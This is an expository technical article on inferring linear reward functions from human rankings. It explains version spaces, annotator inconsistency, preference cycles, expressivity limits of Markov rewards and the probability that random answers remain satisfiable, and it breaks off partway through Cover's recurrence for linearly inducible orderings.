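# Noisy human rankings in preference learning: what happens when no single reward function fits

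## How rankings are turned into a set of candidate reward functions

Preference learning is a way to infer what a person wants from how they rank options. A program called the learner shows an expert two or more options, the expert ranks them from best to worst, and the learner searches for a rule that reproduces the ranking. The rule is usually a reward function, which assigns each option a single number, with higher numbers meaning better options. Reward functions matter most in reinforcement learning, where a system tries out different behaviours and keeps whichever earn the most reward. The reward function is then the system's only specification of the task, so any mistake in it leads to mistaken behaviour.

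Engineers can also write the reward function by hand, and many do, with mixed results. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block across a table but slid the whole table instead, and a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and spun in circles. Experts seem to make such mistakes too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 expert practitioners to set the rewards for a small grid world where an agent must keep itself fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of the 30, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy (the rule for acting that collects the most reward) differed significantly from what they intended. They had typically scored each step by how good it looked, but the algorithm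 adds up the scores over a whole run.

Tuning by hand is also slow. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners adjusted the eight reward weights of a simulated moon lander. Six saw a score for how well their weights matched a domain expert's preferences, and five did not. The five without the score made about 50 adjustments each on average, and landers trained on their final weights touched down on the pad in 20% of test runs. The six with the score averaged 44 adjustments, and their landers succeeded in 63% of runs. The groups are tiny, but even the better result is poor for a standard practice problem.

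*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that reward functions written by language models typically far surpass human-written ones. But high scores do not guarantee the intended behaviour. In that benchmark, one simulated care robot trained with such a function to scratch a patient's itch scored well, even though at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the reward they wanted, but the function it wrote was often no better aligned than one written with no description.

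Experts who compare behaviors don't have to put the goal into numbers. Palan and colleagues argue that comparing is also easier than giving a demonstration, especially when the expert would have to steer a robot arm through a clumsy interface. Comparisons also let experts judge how they want the robot to behave, which may differ from how they would behave themselves. For example, people do not want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they do.

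### Options, features and weights

An option is anything the expert can compare, such as a recorded run of a robot (a trajectory), an answer from a language model, or a whole policy. To generalize across options, the learner needs measurements of them, called features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives two examples from driving: trip duration in seconds measures the aim of saving time, and a satisfaction rating measures the aim of sparing the passenger discomfort. Adding up each of the d features over a run gives the option a list of d feature totals.

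The simplest reward function is a weighted sum of an option's feature totals. If w is the list of weights and a is the list of feature totals for option A, the reward of A is w · a. Most work in this area assumes this linear form. It is less restrictive than it looks because a feature can be arbitrarily complicated, even a value computed inside a neural network, but someone must choose the features first. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no ranking, so only the direction of w matters.

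The learner's hypothesis class is the set of reward functions it considers. Here it contains one reward function for each possible list of weights.

As a running example, suppose a dispatcher judges a courier robot on two features, speed and smoothness, in that order. Speed has weight θ and smoothness has weight 1 − θ. Because the weights must add up to 1, doubling both of them can't produce another candidate. The true value is θ = 0.3, so the dispatcher cares a little more than twice as much about smoothness as about speed. The learner isn't given this value, and its hypothesis class is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

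### What one comparison rules out

Suppose the expert prefers A to B. If the expert's answer follows a linear reward, A must score higher:

w · a > w · b, which is the same as w · (a − b) > 0.

The answer constrains the weights w, which are the only unknown because the feature lists a and b are known. The weights for which w · (a − b) equals zero form a flat boundary through the origin, a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. A has the higher reward on one side of the boundary, and B has the higher reward on the other. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, call the side consistent with the answer a half-space. The term is exact because whenever w lies on one side, −w lies on the other, so the boundary cuts the space of all weights into equal parts. The constraint treats the answer as certain, whereas under the widely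 used Bradley-Terry model, weights on that side only make the answer more probable than the alternative.

Each later answer removes part of what the earlier ones left, and the share it removes can vary. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measure each cut in bits. Removing half of what remains is worth one bit, and removing three quarters is worth two. A learner that picks its own questions cannot expect more than one bit per answer, because it does not know in advance which side of the cut will remain. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, estimated that each randomly chosen correct constraint also removes about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so k constraints leave about 1/2^k of them and seven are enough to remove 99%. This is a rough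 guide to how fast the region shrinks, since the derivation assumes that the wrong candidates are spread evenly over the constraints, and Brown, Goo and Niekum concede that nobody can sample such constraints in practice.

For the courier, a convenient family of questions has a dial t, set between 0 and 1. Option A has features (1 − t, 0), some speed and no smoothness. Option B has features (0, t), some smoothness and no speed. Their rewards are

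A: θ(1 − t) = θ − θt
B: (1 − θ)t = t − θt

The term θt appears in both, so A wins exactly when θ > t, and each answer shows which side of t θ is on. In *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026), the unknown is also a single number, and each preference shows which side of the midpoint between two items that number is on.

Take two questions, both answered correctly.

- With t = 0.5, A is (0.5, 0) and scores 0.15, while B is (0, 0.5) and scores 0.35. The dispatcher prefers B, so θ < 0.5.
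- With t = 0.2, A is (0.8, 0) and scores 0.24, while B is (0, 0.2) and scores 0.14. The dispatcher prefers A, so θ > 0.2.

The remaining candidates lie between 0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes the true value, 0.3. The first answer removed half of the candidates. The second removed two fifths of the rest, a little less than one bit. A dial setting of 0.25 would have evenly split the candidates left after the first answer.

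### Longer rankings

An expert who ranks k options provides k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) gives the counts as three pairs for three items, six for four and ten for five. Palan and colleagues asked for full rankings because recording only the favourite loses the order of the other options.

The learner needs constraints only for adjacent pairs in a ranking. If the expert ranks A over B over C, these constraints are w · (a − b) > 0 and w · (b − c) > 0. Adding them gives w · (a − c) > 0, the constraint for A over C. In the same way, the k − 1 adjacent constraints from a ranking of k items imply all the others.

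Ranking the four options from the courier's two questions together adds comparisons that narrow θ further. Under θ = 0.3, the dispatcher would rank them (0, 0.5), (0.8, 0), (0.5, 0), then (0, 0.2), with scores of 0.35, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.14. The first adjacent pair requires 0.5(1 − θ) > 0.8θ, or θ < 0.385. The second requires only that θ be positive. The third requires 0.5θ > 0.2(1 − θ), or θ > 0.286. The full ranking therefore implies the limits of 0.2 and 0.5 from the two separate questions and narrows θ to between 0.286 and 0.385, a range about a third as wide.

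The pairs within one ranking overlap heavily, which affects other kinds of learner too. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human rankings, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which makes 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs are so correlated that shuffling them into the training data as if they were separate made the reward model overfit, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

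### The version space

The version space is the set of all hypotheses in the class that agree with every ranking received so far. After two questions, the courier's version space is the interval from 0.2 to 0.5. In general, the version space is the overlap of all the half-spaces. Different authors call it the feasible set, the feasible reward region or the set of human-aligned reward functions.

With linear rewards, the version space is convex, meaning that any blend of two surviving weight lists also survives. Standard linear programming methods can find a member of it or show that there is none. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same methods to choose questions. For a new pair A and B, they compute the smallest and largest values of w · (a − b) over the version space. If both have the same sign, every surviving reward function orders the pair the same way, so there is no need to ask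 the expert. If the signs differ, the surviving reward functions disagree about the order. Shi and Knox place each new boundary through a central point of the region. The number of questions this takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and only with the logarithm of the precision required.

In this hypothesis class, the version space normally contains infinitely many reward functions, and otherwise it is empty. A weight list that satisfies a finite number of strict inequalities satisfies each by some margin, so a small enough change to the weights violates none of them. The courier's interval can shrink to a width of a thousandth, but no finite set of answers to dial questions will narrow it to exactly 0.3.

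A second source of ambiguity is the limited range of behaviours available to compare, which remains however many answers are collected. If every route open to the courier were equally smooth, the second entry of a − b would always be zero, and no ranking of routes could reveal how much the dispatcher values smoothness. More generally, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that when the behaviours possible in one environment do not differ in all the directions that matter in another, some wrong reward functions remain consistent with even unlimited, perfect feedback from the first. The learner may therefore behave well in the first environment but badly in the second.

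### Ambiguity under a total ranking

Rankings still compare well with the other obvious source of information, demonstrations by an expert who acts optimally. Any given policy is optimal under infinitely many reward functions. Brown and colleagues measure this ambiguity as the volume of the surviving region, counting only weight lists of length at most one so that the volume is finite. They prove that a learner who knows the correct ranking of all policies, from best to worst, is left with no more ambiguity than one who knows only which policy is best.

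Knowing which policy is best gives one constraint for each other policy, namely that the best policy scores at least as high. A total ranking includes all of these constraints and adds more between the other policies. Extra constraints can only remove candidates, so the reward functions that fit the total ranking all lie within the region that fits the best policy alone.

In the courier example, if the learner knows only that (0, 0.5) is the best of the four options, θ can be anything from 0 to 0.385. The full ranking narrows that range to 0.286 to 0.385. The two regions can be the same, most obviously when there are only two policies to rank, so the result is stated as "no more" rather than "less".

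The extra constraints provide information about the options that an optimal expert never takes. Brown and colleagues give an example with three possible actions, in which the expert always picks the first. A reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for each of the others explains this behaviour perfectly, but it gives the other two the same value when one is far worse. If the first action later stops working, a learner with that reward has no reason to avoid the worse of the remaining two.

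No expert could rank every policy, and with only a few answers, demonstrations can narrow down the reward function more than comparisons do. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region of candidate reward functions, because each one imposes many constraints at once. Comparisons did better when the number of queries was unlimited.

### What realizability guarantees

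So far we have assumed that the version space is not empty. This relies on realizability, the assumption that some member of the hypothesis class agrees with everything the expert says. Muslimani and colleagues formally assume realizability for one of their theorems and note that the assumption is common in preference learning theory.

If the true reward belongs to the class and the expert's answers are correct, no number of answers can rule out the true reward. The expert ranks A over B only if the true weights give A the higher score, so the true weights satisfy every constraint the answers impose. The version space is therefore never empty, and when all the remaining reward functions rank a pair the same way, that ranking is correct because the true reward is among them. After the courier's two questions, the learner can safely answer any dial question below 0.2 or above 0.5 on the dispatcher's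 behalf. Between those values it could be wrong. For example, a learner that settled on θ = 0.45 would choose A at t = 0.4, where the dispatcher would choose B.

A version space can be non-empty without containing the true reward. Shi and Knox guarantee that their constraints never conflict by asking only questions whose boundary passes through the current region, so some weights survive whichever answer the expert gives, including a wrong one. The true reward is guaranteed to survive only if it is in the learner's reward class (realizability) and the expert answers correctly. Real experts can violate either condition, for instance by preferring options in a cycle or by caring about a feature missing from the learner's list.

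## Ways an expert's rankings can fail to fit any single reward function

Rankings can rule out every reward function in the hypothesis class, leaving the version space empty, for four reasons. An expert who has a true reward may give some wrong answers by mistake. An expert's preferences may be cyclic. The expert may be consistent but want something that no member of the class can express. Finally, the rankings may come from several people, or from one person who applies different standards at different times, while the learner assumes they come from one expert with fixed standards. These problems call for different responses. Repeating a question can expose a mistake, for example, but it won't add a feature that the hypothesis class lacks.

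### Slips by an expert who has a true reward

The courier's dispatcher has a true value of θ = 0.3 and has already preferred B at a dial setting of t = 0.5, which requires θ < 0.5. Suppose the next question uses t = 0.6 and the dispatcher reads the screen too fast and picks A, which requires θ > 0.6. No value satisfies both conditions, so the version space is empty, even though the class contains the true reward.

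The natural test is to repeat the question later. If the dispatcher usually answers correctly, most repeats will favour B and the conflict will go away. A dispatcher whose preferences form a stable cycle, or who has a stable concern that the features leave out, will give the same conflicting answer again.

People often change their answers when they judge the same pair twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of language-model answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The model had used stored facts about the person for only one answer in each pair. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Someone choosing among the five responses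 at random would have matched 40% of the time. Some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals, and ten people is a small group. Still, the researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences. They later tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments, which left 291 of the 673 strict preferences.

These changes are slips only if the annotator has a true preference to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often don't. It cites survey research from 1964 in which people were asked the same political questions months apart and gave essentially random answers on several issues. Annotators may also invent an opinion to be cooperative, or form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

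Ghafouri and colleagues found in two collections of ratings that the inconsistency is also biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors had been equally likely to raise or lower a rating, the averages would have stayed roughly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons of two concrete answers rest on stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better.

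*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that when language models stand in for human experts, their answers also depart significantly from any single set of dollar values. What a learner concludes may therefore depend arbitrarily on the form of the questions. Since people are inconsistent too, the model's consistency should be compared with that of the people it replaces.

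### Cycles in one person's preferences

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has cyclic preferences. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Suppose the dispatcher goes by smoothness when two runs clearly differ in it, and otherwise picks the faster run. Here are three runs, scored from 1 to 3:

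- A: speed 3, smoothness 1
- B: speed 2, smoothness 2
- C: speed 1, smoothness 3

If only a gap of 2 in smoothness counts as clear, the dispatcher prefers A to B and B to C for speed, but C to A for smoothness. Asking again would produce the same answers, because each one follows the dispatcher's rule.

No reward function can reproduce these answers. A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, so A would have to score higher than itself. Cycles are also the only obstacle, provided the learner may give each option any score at all. For a finite set of strict preferences without a cycle, this procedure always finds suitable scores:

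1. Start at any option. If the expert prefers another option to it, move to that one, and keep going. Without a cycle the path never revisits an option, so it must end at one to which the expert prefers nothing.
2. Give that option the highest score not yet used, and remove it.
3. Repeat with the options that remain.

If the expert prefers X to Y, the procedure cannot remove Y while X remains, so it removes X first and gives it the higher score. The procedure also detects cycles, because a cycle will eventually leave it with a group in which every option loses to another.

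When the expert has compared every pair, checking groups of three is enough to detect any cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three. If some pairs were not compared, this check can miss a cycle. For example, suppose the expert prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but never compared A with C or B with D. These preferences form a cycle, but no group of three contains one.

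A single ranking of a whole list can't contain a cycle, since some item has to come first and some other item last. An expert with cyclic preferences still has to put the items in order, so a learning algorithm that collects only one full ranking can't detect the cycle.

The usual measure of inconsistency, from the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith, counts cyclic triples. Their coefficient is found by dividing the number of cyclic triples by the largest number possible and subtracting the result from 1. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like labels on maps, uses this coefficient to check whether each participant can judge reliably.

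Any measured rate of transitivity should be compared with the rate expected from random answers. Three items form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of answers without ties, and two of them are cycles. Someone answering at random would therefore be transitive (free of cycles) on 75% of triples on average. If ties are allowed, there are 27 patterns, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) counts only 13 of them, or 48%, as transitive. Ties also allow more triples to be inconsistent. With four options and no ties, at most two of the four triples can be cyclic, but *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that with ties all four can be inconsistent.

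People can do very well against that baseline. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites earlier work on judging documents in which at least 98% of the triples from a single judge were transitive. Choosing the better document for a search is a fairly easy task with something close to a right answer, so this is probably weak evidence about matters of taste.

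Psychologists have long disagreed about whether observed preference cycles are real. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky (1969) offered people a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rose slightly at each step while the prize fell. Some participants took the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, whose odds looked much alike, but took the better odds when choosing between the two ends of the series. They were following the dispatcher's rule, with prizes and odds in place of speed and smoothness. Each person made every choice many times, so an isolated slip could not explain the pattern. But Tversky had picked these participants because they showed signs of it in a preliminary session, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

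Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that people may change their minds between occasions while being consistent on each one. Counting their repeated choices can then produce a cycle that they never held. Any one consistent order agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if a person only ever switches between consistent orders, the three choice frequencies can add up to at most 2. Switching could therefore explain frequencies of 60% for each preference, which add up to 1.8, but not frequencies of 75%, which add up to 2.25. When Regenwetter and colleagues ran new experiments with similar gambles, nearly all participants' choices stayed within limits of this kind.

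Their objection makes cyclic preferences look rarer than simple counts do, but a single reward function still doesn't fit a person who switches between preference orders, because there is no one order for the learner to find.

### A hypothesis class that is too small

An expert's rankings can also be consistent and still fit no reward function available to the learner. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example with three options, a, b and c, that have a single feature, worth 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward with weight w gives them rewards of 0, w and 2w. From best to worst, the order is c, b, a if w is positive and a, b, c if w is negative. No weight can produce the other four possible orders, which put b first or last, because b's reward is always halfway between the other two.

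An ordinary preference for a middle option can be impossible to express with the available features. Suppose the only feature is speed, and the dispatcher likes a moderate pace (b) best, then a fast one (c), then a slow one (a). This order contains no cycle, and the scores 3, 2 and 1 fit it, but no weight on speed produces it. The learner needs another feature, such as the square of the speed. Options a, b and c then become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the weights (2.4, −1) give them scores of 0, 1.4 and 0.8, which match the dispatcher's order. Nasipuri and colleagues instead keep the original features and add an adjustable amount, called slack, to each option's score.

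### A test for linear rewards

For linear rewards there is an exact test of whether a set of answers has a solution. Let v₁, v₂, …, vₘ be the difference vectors from the m answers, each the preferred option's features minus the rejected one's, so that weights w fit the answers if every w · vᵢ > 0. By Gordan's theorem, which Nasipuri and colleagues apply to rankings, no such w exists exactly when there are numbers μ₁, …, μₘ, none negative and not all zero, for which

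μ₁v₁ + μ₂v₂ + … + μₘvₘ = 0.

If such numbers exist, the answers conflict. If some w fitted all the answers, multiplying both sides by w would give a positive total on the left but zero on the right.

The converse also holds. The weighted averages of the difference vectors form a convex region. If no suitable μ exists, this region does not contain the origin, so its nearest point to the origin, p, is nonzero. Because the region is convex, all of it lies on or beyond the hyperplane through p perpendicular to the line from the origin to p. Every difference vector therefore satisfies p · vᵢ ≥ p · p > 0, so the weights in p fit all the answers.

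The order b, c, a is a small example. Preferring b to c gives the difference 1 − 2 = −1, and preferring c to a gives 2 − 0 = 2. The constraints are therefore −w > 0 and 2w > 0, which conflict. Multiplying the first difference by 2 and the second by 1 gives a sum of 2(−1) + 1(2) = 0, which proves that no w satisfies both constraints. With hundreds of answers and many features, the conflict can't be seen by inspection, but linear programming can still find the multipliers. Only answers with nonzero multipliers contribute to the proof, so those are the ones worth asking about again.

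Any limits on the weights also count as constraints. The dispatcher's slip gives the difference (0.4, −0.6), and the earlier correct answer at t = 0.5 gives (−0.5, 0.5). These two do not conflict by themselves, since someone who disliked both speed and smoothness, with weights of −1.2 and −1, would give both answers. But the courier's class does not allow negative weights. For smoothness, this limit has the vector (0, 1). Adding it makes the constraints conflict, because five times the slip's vector plus four times the earlier answer's vector plus (0, 1) equals zero.

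A cycle always fails the test, because (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. To tell a cycle from a shortage of features, Nasipuri and colleagues regroup the sum by option. Each comparison adds its multiplier to the preferred option's total and subtracts it from the other's. In a cycle every total is zero, so the sum is zero whatever the options' feature values are. In the case of b, c, a, the totals are 2 for b, −1 for c and −1 for a, and the sum is zero only because of the single feature's values. Once the learner adds the square of the speed as a feature, the same multipliers no longer give zero. If the preferences contain no cycle, some set of extra features will always remove the conflict.

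This doesn't prove that the expert cares about those features. A dispatcher who cares only about speed but made a mistake when comparing b with c would also produce the order b, c, a. The learner would have to repeat that comparison before deciding whether to add a feature.

### Rewards that score one step at a time

In reinforcement learning, the class of reward functions is often too small for a different reason. Standard methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, and sum it over the steps of a run. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an order on policies and an order on trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

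Their main example also works with the courier. A delivery has two legs, and the robot can take either the road or the path on each. The dispatcher wants it to take the road on one leg and the path on the other, in either order, perhaps to monitor both routes. Let r₁ and p₁ be the rewards for road and path on the first leg, and r₂ and p₂ those for the second.

- The good runs score r₁ + p₂ and p₁ + r₂.
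- The bad runs score r₁ + r₂ and p₁ + p₂.

The two good runs and the two bad runs have the same total reward, r₁ + p₁ + r₂ + p₂. If each good run had a higher reward than each bad one, the good pair would have the larger total, which is impossible. This is the same infeasibility test, with both multipliers equal to 1. Many methods discount later rewards, but this multiplies r₂ and p₂ by the same number, so the two totals remain equal.

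Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, typically in an environment with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to check whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, at least some of the sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares don't show how often practical tasks will fail, because real tasks aren't random sets of policies. Some failures are also harmless, as in one of their examples, where the reward would have to separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

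The courier's problem disappears if the reward can depend on the past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that redefining the states can resolve a counterexample of this kind. If the state on the second leg includes which route the robot took on the first, the reward can be 1 for switching and 0 for repeating. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines, which keep a small record of what has happened, can express the same kind of ordering when Markov rewards cannot. Abel and colleagues left such rewards out partly because a reward that may depend on the whole history is much harder to learn, since the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

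### Several experts, or several standards, pooled as one

Rankings pooled from several people can conflict even if each person is consistent. If the learner keeps every constraint, a single disagreement empties the version space, because A over B from one person and B over A from another form a cycle that no reward function can satisfy.

Low agreement rates overstate how often people contradict each other outright. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they directly opposed each other only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one of them had declared a tie. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs of answers and found opposite verdicts in 6.5% of cases, excluding ties. But even at a rate of 10% per pair, two people who compare the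 same 20 pairs have only a 12% chance of never contradicting each other, if disagreements are independent.

The obvious remedy is to go by the majority on each pair. This too can fail, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century. Suppose three dispatchers rank three runs:

- First dispatcher: A, B, C
- Second dispatcher: B, C, A
- Third dispatcher: C, A, B

Of three dispatchers, the first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so no single reward function agrees with the majority on all three pairs, even though each dispatcher has a reward function.

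Liu and colleagues studied how likely such cycles are when annotators rank a language model's responses. They assume that each annotator strictly ranks all the responses and that the rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. They prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

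Adding annotators has a much weaker effect. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. As the number of annotators grows, this share rises only to about 8.8%.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to cases where some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and each annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. As long as the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 as responses are added. But more annotators can help here, because the chance that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is more than half if A's weight is larger. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the majority preferences of a large enough group will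 almost certainly follow the weights and therefore contain no cycle.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but the theorem counts even a single cycle among thousands of responses as a failure. A reward function could still agree with the majority on almost every pair. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* pooled many workers' judgments of documents and found that, on average, 96% of triples with strict preferences were transitive. When workers could declare ties, the figure fell to 75%. Much of the intransitivity came from the ties themselves. If the workers rated A equal to B and B equal to C, they rated A equal to C only 32% of the time. Small differences that people overlook one at a time can add up to one they notice. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*,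 Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) expect pooled preferences to be most troublesome on subjective, open-ended tasks, where people differ more.

The learner can test whether pooling caused the misfit by checking each person's answers separately. If each person's answers fit a reward function but the combined answers don't, the conflict is between people. This test requires data that record who gave each answer, and enough overlapping comparisons from each person for a cycle to show up. It cannot show why people differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, and clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

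The same thing can happen within one expert, and then the answers can't be separated by who gave them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a language model that sometimes chooses according to the order A, B, C and sometimes according to B, C, A. If it uses the first order when comparing A with B and the second when comparing A with C, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Asking each question many times and taking the majority answer would remove this cycle, because with only two orders the majority always follows the more frequent one, but it would also hide the other order completely. The researchers instead fit a model with several hidden orders and recover both.

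Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise answers alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. Suppose half of a group ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair then splits evenly, just as it would if everyone ranked the options at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases because nobody in the divided group ranks B first.

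## Why a small number of rankings can usually be satisfied

An expert's mistakes show up in a version space only when they empty it, which a few answers seldom do. A linear reward with d features can fit almost any d answers, including careless or random ones. With more than d answers, conflicts become possible and eventually likely. How soon this happens depends on the number of features, how often the expert errs, and whether the answers come from separate comparisons or one long ranking.

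### Any d independent comparisons have a solution

Suppose the learner asks m questions, with m no larger than d, and turns each answer into a difference vector as before. The vectors v₁, …, vₘ are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In that case the equations

w · v₁ = 1, w · v₂ = 1, …, w · vₘ = 1

always have a solution, because there are at least as many unknown weights as equations and no equation repeats or contradicts the others. Those weights satisfy every constraint, since each w · vᵢ only has to be positive. If the expert had given the opposite answer to one question, its vector would have the opposite sign, but the vectors would still be independent. So all 2^m possible sets of answers have a solution. The infeasibility test can't find a conflict here either, because independent vectors have no weighted sum equal to zero unless every multiplier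 is zero.

The dispatcher's slip conflicted with the earlier correct answer only because the courier's hypothesis class ruled out negative weights. Limits like this one expose errors much earlier. Five different dial settings cut the courier's range for θ into six intervals, so only 6 of the 32 possible sets of answers fit. If the weights could be negative, 10 would fit. Shi and Knox also start from non-negative weights by default, which assumes the designer has set up every feature so that more of it is better.

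For a single ranking, the learner needs only the constraints between adjacent options, so d + 1 options described by d features give d constraints. The difference vectors in these constraints are independent if the options are in general position. For example, three options described by two features must not lie on one line, and four options described by three features must not lie in one plane. A linear reward can then reproduce any ranking of up to d + 1 options. This is why adding a second feature, the square of the speed, was enough to make the order b, c, a possible for three speeds.

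Nasipuri and colleagues checked this in simulations with six options and five random features. After they removed any cycles from the majority preferences of three simulated annotators, their methods always found a linear reward that fitted the remaining preferences, however much the annotators disagreed.

Constraints from separate rankings add up in the same way. Nasipuri and colleagues also used data in which groups of five people ranked four statements on each question, with 768 features describing each statement. A ranking of four statements gives three adjacent constraints, so if there are no accidental alignments, a linear reward can reproduce one ranking for each of 256 questions, even if the rankings are random. When Nasipuri and colleagues fitted the majority preferences on 500 questions at a time, their best method violated only 1.4% of them. But they measured this on the questions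 they used for fitting, where 768 features leave a lot of room to fit arbitrary preferences.

### Random answers to more than d questions

Now suppose the expert flips a coin for every answer. The probability that some weights fit all m answers is the number of answer sets that have a solution, divided by 2^m. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short way to count these sets by adding one question at a time.

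Let N(m, d) be the number of answer sets with a solution for m questions and d features. The questions must again be free of accidental alignments, which here means that any d of the difference vectors are independent. Each answer set that already has a solution falls into one of two cases when the learner asks another question:

1. Some of the weights that fit the old answers lie exactly on the new question's boundary, where its two options tie. A tiny change to these weights in either direction breaks the tie without violating any old constraint, so both answers to the new question fit.
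2. None of the weights that fit lie on the boundary. They are all on the same side of it, so only one answer fits.

The boundary is a space with one dimension fewer, so the number of answer sets in the first case is N(m, d − 1). Each of these counts twice, which gives

N(m + 1, d) = N(m, d) + N(m, d − 1).

With one question, both answers fit, so N(1, d) = 2. With one feature, the only choice is whether its weight is positive or negative, so N(m, 1) = 2. Working up from these values and dividing by 2^m gives the probability that the version space is not empty:

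P(m, d) = 2^−(m−1) × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)],

where C(m − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m − 1. Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, credits this form to J. G. Wendel, who published it in 1962, and notes that several others, including Thomas Cover, proved equivalent results at about the same time. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the underlying count back to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

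With five features, the probabilities are:

| Comparisons (m) | Answer sets with a solution | All answer sets | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 2,942 | 32,768 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 10,072 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

The formula is also the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When m = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of the two sides comes up at most d − 1 times. Heads and tails are equally likely to be that side, so the probability is one half for any number of features.

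The change around this point becomes sharper as d grows. With 50 features, some reward fits all of 75 random answers more than 99% of the time, but fits all of 150 less than once in 10,000 tries. So if a learner with 50 features has asked only 75 questions, finding a reward that fits every answer is no evidence that the expert was paying attention.

### Whole rankings

A long ranking is a much stricter test. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, imagined an art judge who scores each painting by a weighted average of its d attributes, and asked how many different rankings of n paintings such a judge could produce. If Q(n, d) is that number, then

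Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n × Q(n, d − 1),

with Q(2, d) = 2 and Q(n, 1) = 2.

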